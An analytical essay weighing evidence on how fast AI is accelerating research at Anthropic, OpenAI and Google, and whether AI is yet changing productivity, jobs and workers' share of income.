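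Computing power is the obvious limit on how much AI can speed up its own research. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a thousand automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Ideas also get harder to find because researchers pursue the easy ones first.

While these limits lie inside the company, Narayanan and Kapoor think the main one lies outside it, because advanced AI needs real-world feedback. Developers get much of that feedback only by deploying their systems, at whatever speed their customers allow, so a laboratory could automate all of its programming and still have to wait for it. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, though this wouldn't refute it outright, because their case also rests on slow adoption. The pace of research inside the companies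 is therefore a test of their view as well as of the AI Futures Project's.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

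In public, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay gives the later rate as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

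The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it is calculated on the assumption that METR's main method of analysis is right. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

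Most of the reasons for that judgement are secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists what was removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team members received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

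Trusting METR therefore gives a reader reason to believe more than the published graph supports, which is only a range that starts at 1.1.

Anthropic's own documents are broadly consistent with METR's estimate. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

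Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it meets if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

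### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. The acceleration is the part of the pace above the old rate, so the calculation is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The speed-up can also be divided multiplicatively, by taking 1.9 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.67. Both results round to the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, five days after METR's assessment. They wrote that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

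Both calculations start from METR's numbers, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic. If the true acceleration is 1.4, attributing the same 80% to AI gives 1.32. If it is 1.9 but AI accounts for only half of it, the result is 1.45. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain and thought causes other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

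Even 1.7 is a larger effect than it sounds. Cotra explains why by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each had supplied half of it, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She puts the plausible range at two to three times. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and experiments. On a simple model in which the two matter equally,

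research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so that doubling the effort with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then adds something for the easy ideas running out, and arrives at about tenfold. It would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This match is weaker evidence than it appears. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected in May that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing and because people judge their own speed-up badly. The calculation also depends heavily on its starting point. With an AI-driven pace of 1.32 instead of 2, and progress again split evenly between algorithms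 and computing power, researchers would need to work only about 2.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Forecasts that lengthened and then shortened

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario had full automation of coding lead to superintelligence within 2027. By the end of the year, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

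*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then compared the scenario's first year with what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on a widely used test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the team now thought it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

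The forecast timelines were getting shorter again by then. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an "automated coder" had a 50% chance of existing, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

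| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

METR's assessment produced the largest change. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that milestone, a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, since in August he had not expected even coding to be fully automated until about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

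They reached the mid-2028 date by extending the speed-up that employees report, and the late 2027 date by extending, in the same way, Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated. For the earliest median, February 2027, they took the project's existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026.

There is reason to doubt that last method. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. If METR's finding was four times as likely when the speed-up is really that large as when it isn't, the finding raises those odds only to 1 to 6, or about a 14% chance. Someone who fully believed the August model should have concluded that METR's number was probably too high.

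The team instead concluded that its model was wrong. This is reasonable, because the people who build a model know how shaky its assumptions are. But the team tried several explanations for the error and could not settle on one, and filtering a broken model's output doesn't make it a good source of dates. The simpler extrapolations are more persuasive. Requiring the speed-up in May to have been about 1.2, which is closer to what people believed at the time, also makes the filtered results less extreme.

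Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the original scenario. The 2025 scenario was therefore more accurate on this measure than the later revisions. The team had lengthened its forecasts partly because it doubted the effect that METR then reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found it strange that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated its own acceleration at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

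The finding favours the AI Futures Project over Narayanan and Kapoor, but by less than the headlines suggested. Both teams had expected research as a whole to speed up only moderately before strong AGI, and a factor of 1.7 can count as moderate. If a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor would have given METR's result a 1% chance in August, and Kokotajlo's model gave it nearly 4%, the likelihood ratio is a little under 4. That shifts the odds substantially, but it is far from showing that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the situation is grim, puts the chance of that at under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

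### A late arrival of an older jump

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a more ordinary explanation for some of what METR saw. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, argued after METR's assessment came out that Anthropic had gone through a change that OpenAI went through earlier. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled and then stayed constant. Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025 and has stayed roughly constant since, as far as the sparse data can show. If AI research were speeding itself up across the industry, the best scores overall should have sped up twice and now be rising at four times the original rate, but they are not.

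Epoch AI's data support the first half of this story. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time for anyone to credit them with the faster rise.

The OpenAI case also weakens one of Cotra's arguments. She reasons that ideas get harder to find, so a company needs ever more research labour to keep up a faster pace. Since Anthropic hires people at about the old rate, she concludes that AI must be supplying the extra labour. But the faster pace that began in 2024 lasted well over a year, and for much of that time AI could not yet do a large share of research. A new training method can apparently keep progress fast for some time without that much help from AI.

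Both explanations are compatible with METR's account. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to the acceleration in October 2026. Its reasons for thinking AI had become the main cause are redacted, so outsiders can't check whether they answer nostalgebraist.

Another possibility is that progress jumped once instead of speeding up. Anthropic's Mythos models, first announced in April 2026, are larger than its earlier ones and scored far above the previous trend. Mowshowitz says that the scores of publicly available models could reasonably be read as a jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Applying METR's 80% to that slope would attribute a speedup of about 1.5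 times to AI.

### What Google and OpenAI reported

If heavy use of AI speeds up research, Anthropic's rivals should see the effect too. Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name. Some parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

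In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the October report may differ mostly in wording. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, and a model that writes most of the code does that even if the overall pace hasn't changed. His remark is a reason not to treat the report as Google's final position, but it should not outweigh the report's evidence, which is an internal index and a count of code changes.

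OpenAI's evidence lies somewhere in between. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

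Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave figures on how the company's agents perform in daily work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model. So an intern that can sometimes finish a job of several days may still fail at more than half of the jobs lasting an afternoon. Some researchers nonetheless spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

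By a rough calculation, if an agent finishes 46% of a researcher's tasks and the researcher does the other 54% from scratch, the work goes at most 1.85 times as fast, even if checking takes no time. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over about 90% of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of attempts at Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The same calculation gives a limit of about 4.2. The tasks differ between the companies, and the limit is too low if failed attempts are still useful or if agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Even so, the figures fit a real but moderate speed-up better than a tenfold one.

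Measures of output can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam used the figures from OpenAI and Google to criticize forecasts of imminent superintelligence more broadly. Many of these forecasts depend on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks with those Naam calculated from real work inside the companies, both at 80% success.

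For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The horizon in the AI 2027 scenario was too long by factors of 111 and 114, respectively. An estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents could be relied on four times out of five only for jobs that take a person about 12 minutes, based on OpenAI's figure, or 9 minutes, based on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy.

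Critics raised three objections, which he discusses in an addendum. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. If so, some of his ratios would shrink, but the 12-minute figure would not increase.

They also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and he blames the company, calling its redactions irresponsible. The 76% success rate gives the objection some support. If the objection is right, Google's steady index and Anthropic's doubled pace could both be accurate, and AI research would so far be speeding itself up only at Anthropic.

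The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, matters most for the size of the gap. Real work includes requests that are vague or mistaken, or that depend on something nobody has built. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which is possible only when the tasks are very short. An agent that does most long tasks well could therefore still have a very short horizon at 80%. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours is less affected by this problem, and it suggests that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large but less than a hundredfold.

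Naam's criticism weakens the earlier forecasts more than the latest one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had described the weaknesses of the time horizon and added other methods, and their November update relied most on METR's estimate of pace. But that estimate also comes largely from benchmarks, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If progress on those tasks has doubled while progress on messy work has not, Narayanan and Kapoor's bottleneck would be present within AI laboratories themselves. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the difficulty in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

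### Telling compounding from a one-off gain

If AI research sped up only once, Anthropic's scores would keep rising in a straight line, but more steeply than before. If the speedup compounds, the line should curve upwards. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell which is happening.

An example gives an idea of how long it would take to find out. Start from 29 points a year. With no compounding, the index gains 29 points in the next year and 58 in two years. Now let every 29 points of progress make research faster by half the present pace, so that

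points per year = 29 + 0.5 × (points gained so far)

The index then gains about 38 points in the first year and 100 over two years. But after six months the difference is only two points, and dprkay noticed pairs of models in METR's data that seem to be versions of the same system yet differ by about 1.6 points. A few months of new scores therefore won't be enough to settle the question, though a year of scores might be and two years should be.

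The test could mislead in two ways. If a company buys computing power faster than before, its line will bend upward even if AI contributes nothing new. As models approach the maximum benchmark scores, which Anthropic's are already doing, the index may flatten while their real abilities keep accelerating. The best measurement is therefore algorithmic progress with computing power held constant, repeated for each new generation of models and checked against success on messy internal work. If progress is compounding, this rate will keep rising as each generation is used in the research.

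Davidson applies the same standard to METR's finding, treating it as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. A doubling of pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, which would have stopped the speed-up earlier. It doesn't rule out a shortage that begins at three or five times the old pace, which he always found more plausible. Some improvements may also appear only in larger models, in which case research could not get far ahead of the chip supply. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is mostly redacted.

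OpenAI is a useful second case because it has already had its jump from reasoning models. If the slope of its scores doubles again while its researchers rely more on agents, nostalgebraist's explanation will no longer be enough. If Anthropic's scores keep rising in a straight line through 2027 and neither OpenAI's nor Google's trend bends upward, the AI Futures Project will have mistaken a good year for the start of an explosion. Anthropic could help settle the question sooner by publishing its estimates of algorithmic progress, which are close to the measurement everyone needs. METR has seen these estimates, but they are among the material the company withheld.

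## How fast AI changes output, jobs and wages

Faster research inside AI companies matters to most people only if the results reach the rest of the economy. By late 2026 the national statistics showed little sign of this. American output per hour was growing at about its average rate since 1947, and much of the spending on data centres added nothing to measured growth because the equipment was imported. However, workers' share of income had fallen to the lowest level on record. Critics of concentrated power expect AI to reduce that share, but AI is only one of several possible causes of the fall.

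### Three forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to build up over decades, because developers have to learn from real use before each improvement. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two systems to illustrate this. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took some 20 years to develop, because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most work is more like driving than chess. They also think the popularity of chatbots makes AI seem more widespread than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

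The AI Now Institute expects the gains to go to companies instead of workers or the public, even where AI does the work badly. This could happen when AI is only slightly cheaper than workers. If a firm pays workers $100 for a task and an AI supplier charges $95, the firm switches and saves $5, the supplier receives $95, and the workers lose $100. According to the summary of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), automation takes tasks away from workers but also raises productivity, which creates demand for labour elsewhere. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI, because it takes away the same tasks but creates little new demand for labour.

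The AI Futures Project expects little visible change until AI can do nearly all work, and very fast growth after that. A simple model shows why growth might come so late. Suppose every product needs many different tasks in fixed proportions. AI does a share *s* of them at no cost, and the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks. Then

output = original output / (1 − s)

Automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by only 11%. Automating half of all tasks doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. If the automated share rises steadily, nearly all the growth comes at the end.

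Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this arithmetic and still expect slow growth, because they think the last tasks will be very hard to automate. Economists disagree about this too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites work by Jones on the "weak links" that could prevent growth from accelerating even when AI automates both production and research. It also cites a 2026 model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

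### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known numerical forecast of modest gains comes from Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He made it that year in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, which implies that making a task cheaper raises the productivity of the whole economy by the saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. Acemoglu needed four numbers:

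- AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. This figure came from a study of computer vision.
- AI would cut the labour cost of an automated task by 27%, an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and writing tasks.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the affected tasks.

The first two numbers give the share of the economy's tasks that firms would automate, 4.6%. The other two give the saving on each task, 15.4%. Together,

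0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

so productivity would be about 0.7% higher after ten years, or 0.07% a year. (Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and capital.) Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.05% a year, because the experiments had covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI. GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, would rise by 1.1–1.6% over the decade, as firms would also invest more.

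The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaced the 27% with 175%, the productivity gain it projects for future models, and multiplied only three of the numbers:

0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

This gives a gain of 20% instead of 0.7%, but the comparison isn't fair because it ignores which tasks firms would find profitable to automate and treats a rise in output as an equal fall in cost. A worker who produces 175% more makes each unit at 64% lower labour cost. Putting 64% into Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of 1.7%. Without his assumption that only 23% of the tasks AI could do will be profitable to automate, the gain is about 7%. Better models therefore raise his estimate considerably, but the largest difference comes from how many tasks firms decide to automate, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

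The 23% also looks like the most outdated of his inputs. In the computer vision study, firms had to pay for systems built for particular tasks, whereas they can now use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks without building anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that suggests 0.7% in ten years is too low. It found that AI use in August 2024 could already have raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. Multiplying this by 57%, to make it comparable with Acemoglu's figure, gives 0.07–0.5%, or about 10–70% of his ten-year gain, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. This assumes that workers used all the time they saved to do more work.

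The formula also leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster scientific research. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an interview given after the paper came out, Acemoglu asked where the new tasks for people would come from and said he didn't think anyone knew yet. That is a fair reason not to count on them. But AI has improved most in research since then, and a lasting increase in the pace of discovery would be worth more than any one-off saving on existing tasks.

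### Growth and the data-centre boom

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the quarter before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The boom in AI investment is clear in the first estimate, in which business investment grew at a 12.7% rate and spending on computers and related equipment at 37.4% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

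Estimates of how much AI contributed to US growth differ in large part because they treat imports differently. When a company buys a $1 million server from abroad, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States produced the server. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, attributed nearly 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, before subtracting imports. Goldman Sachs' chief economist said that AI investment had added "basically zero" over the whole year. Tom's Hardware also cites the analyst Joseph Politano, who put the contribution at 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment made up half of growth in the year to mid-2026, also before subtracting imports.

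AI's contribution to growth also varies from quarter to quarter. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to measure it after subtracting imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimates as 0.14 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 points, about a third of all growth, in the first quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) estimates that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled each other out.

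None of these figures measures how useful AI is. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. The investment boom is therefore evidence of what companies expect from AI, but it does little to show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how quickly other firms will benefit.

### Output per hour

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of those benefits. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, so comparisons with a year earlier are more reliable. Year-on-year growth was 2.8% in the first quarter, according to Quartz (2026), then 2.2% in the second and 2.1% in the third, the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau published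 its third-quarter data before the estimate of GDP growth rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, so its next release may show somewhat faster productivity growth.

Productivity has also grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But this period includes the pandemic and three years when most people hadn't heard of chatbots, and 2.1% is also the average since 1947. Businesses have increased output with hardly any more hours of work, which Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sees as a lasting change. It suggests the cause could be greater efficiency, better use of existing staff or the early effects of AI, but national totals can't show which explanation is right.

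*Q3 2026*, by McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, reports that British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is a good result by recent British standards, but statisticians had just changed how they count hours, and the old method gave slower growth.

Acemoglu forecasts a productivity gain too small for data like these to confirm or refute. The revision to a single quarter of American growth changed estimated output by about 0.2%, as much as his forecast gain would add in three years. The data do count against forecasts of a productivity boom by 2026. They don't favour Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a slow build-up over decades, over the AI Futures Project, which expects a sudden surge later on, because neither path would change the national totals much by 2026.

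Surveys of AI use are more informative for now, because use has to spread before productivity can rise much. *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of workers were using generative AI by August 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that only about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. Workers often start using a chatbot before their employer reorganises any work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that reorganisation takes decades, so the measures to watch are the share of working hours that involve AI and the time it saves in each of those hours.

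### What has happened to jobs

Hours worked in American business rose by 0.2% in the year to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A stable total could still hide losses in the jobs most exposed to AI. Two 2025 studies of those jobs reached different conclusions.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not, before and after chatbots arrived. The difference in pay and hours was close to zero, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time.

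In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, such as falling sales. It can't rule out causes that affect the same kind of job at every firm, such as technology companies' overhiring of programmers during the pandemic or the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022.

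Both findings could be correct. Firms usually find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, and the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs. The American result is more worrying because it would be an early sign of a larger change, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker. Both studies ended before the much more capable agents of 2026, so AI's current effect on jobs could be larger than either study found.

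Layoffs that companies blame on AI are weaker evidence than either study. A company with poor sales has reason to tell investors that it is dismissing people because it has become more efficient. On the other hand, counts of these layoffs miss companies that leave vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing people.

A fall in entry-level hiring would be weak evidence for either forecast. In the AI 2027 scenario, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026. The AI Now Institute would also expect employers to use AI against workers with little bargaining power, and Narayanan accepts that the internet devastated some professions while helping people in most others. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he uses radiology to warn against predicting job losses from what AI can do. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists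 because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doesn't attribute this to some identifiable task that radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than its tasks.

### Why workers' share of income fell

The labour share is the part of income that workers receive as wages and benefits. In American business outside farming, it fell from 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A different measure, covering the whole economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

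The labour share can be written as

labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

so it falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices together. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 3.7%, but consumer prices rose slightly faster. Workers produced 2.2% more per hour than a year earlier and could buy 0.1% less with an hour's pay.

Automation could cause this by letting firms produce more with less labour. Market power could cause it without any new technology, because a firm with few competitors can raise prices without raising pay. The business cycle could also cause it, because profits tend to rise before wages in a boom. Each explanation implies different accompanying changes.

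| Cause | What should come with it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Faster productivity growth, with the labour share falling most inside firms that adopt AI | Mixed: productivity grew by 2.2% in business as a whole in the year to mid-2026, but by 3.1% at nonfinancial corporations |
| Market power | Prices rising faster than costs, and high profits that last after the boom | Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% in a year; too early to know if it will last |
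| Business cycle | Pay catching up and the labour share recovering within a few years | Profit per unit last grew this fast in 2021, before ChatGPT existed |

The 2021 comparison is a good reason for caution. Profits surged then because the economy was reopening after the pandemic, not because of generative AI. In 2026 fuel prices were soaring, which reduces what wages can buy whether or not employers use AI.

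The data-centre boom may also lower the measured labour share without replacing any workers. The 49.6% is a share of gross income, which includes depreciation, the value equipment loses through wear and ageing. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so an economy that owns more of them needs more income to replace them. Subtracting depreciation from income before calculating the labour share would remove this effect.

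The best way to find the cause of a fall in the labour share would be to link surveys of AI use to firms' payrolls, sales and profits. If productivity rose and the labour share fell at firms that adopted AI, while the labour share at similar firms didn't change, automation would be the likely cause. If each firm's labour share stayed about the same but sales moved to firms where it had always been low, concentration would explain more of the fall. If the labour share fell by a similar amount at adopters and non-adopters and then recovered, that would suggest the business cycle was the cause. The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, so much of the work would be linking existing records.

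Until then, the record low should change opinions only a little, because the labour share was already near its lowest level at the start of 2026. Suppose the chance of a new low that year was 90% if AI was moving income to owners and 60% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise someone's confidence in the AI explanation from 50% to 60%.

There is better evidence for the AI Now Institute's claim that AI can hurt people whether or not it works. The economist Dean Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the data-centre building boom is taking resources away from everyone else. Businesses report that they can't find construction workers, and spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. In the third quarter, computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, while housing investment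 fell at a 3.3% rate. Many people also blame AI spending for higher long-term interest rates, though Baker isn't sure they are right. A family that can't afford a new home as a result is worse off even if the data centres prove useless.

### The bubble as a forecast

In 2025, the AI Now Institute called AI a bubble, noting that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion while valued at $61.5 billion, and that OpenAI had lost $5 billion while valued at $300 billion. The bubble had not burst by December 2026. That September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, more than the company's valuation in the institute's report.

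The institute's claim that AI had no profitable uses in sight therefore now looks wrong, since customers don't usually spend that much on something they find useless. But the companies could still fail to earn back what they are spending on computing power, so whether investors are paying too much for AI remains an open question.

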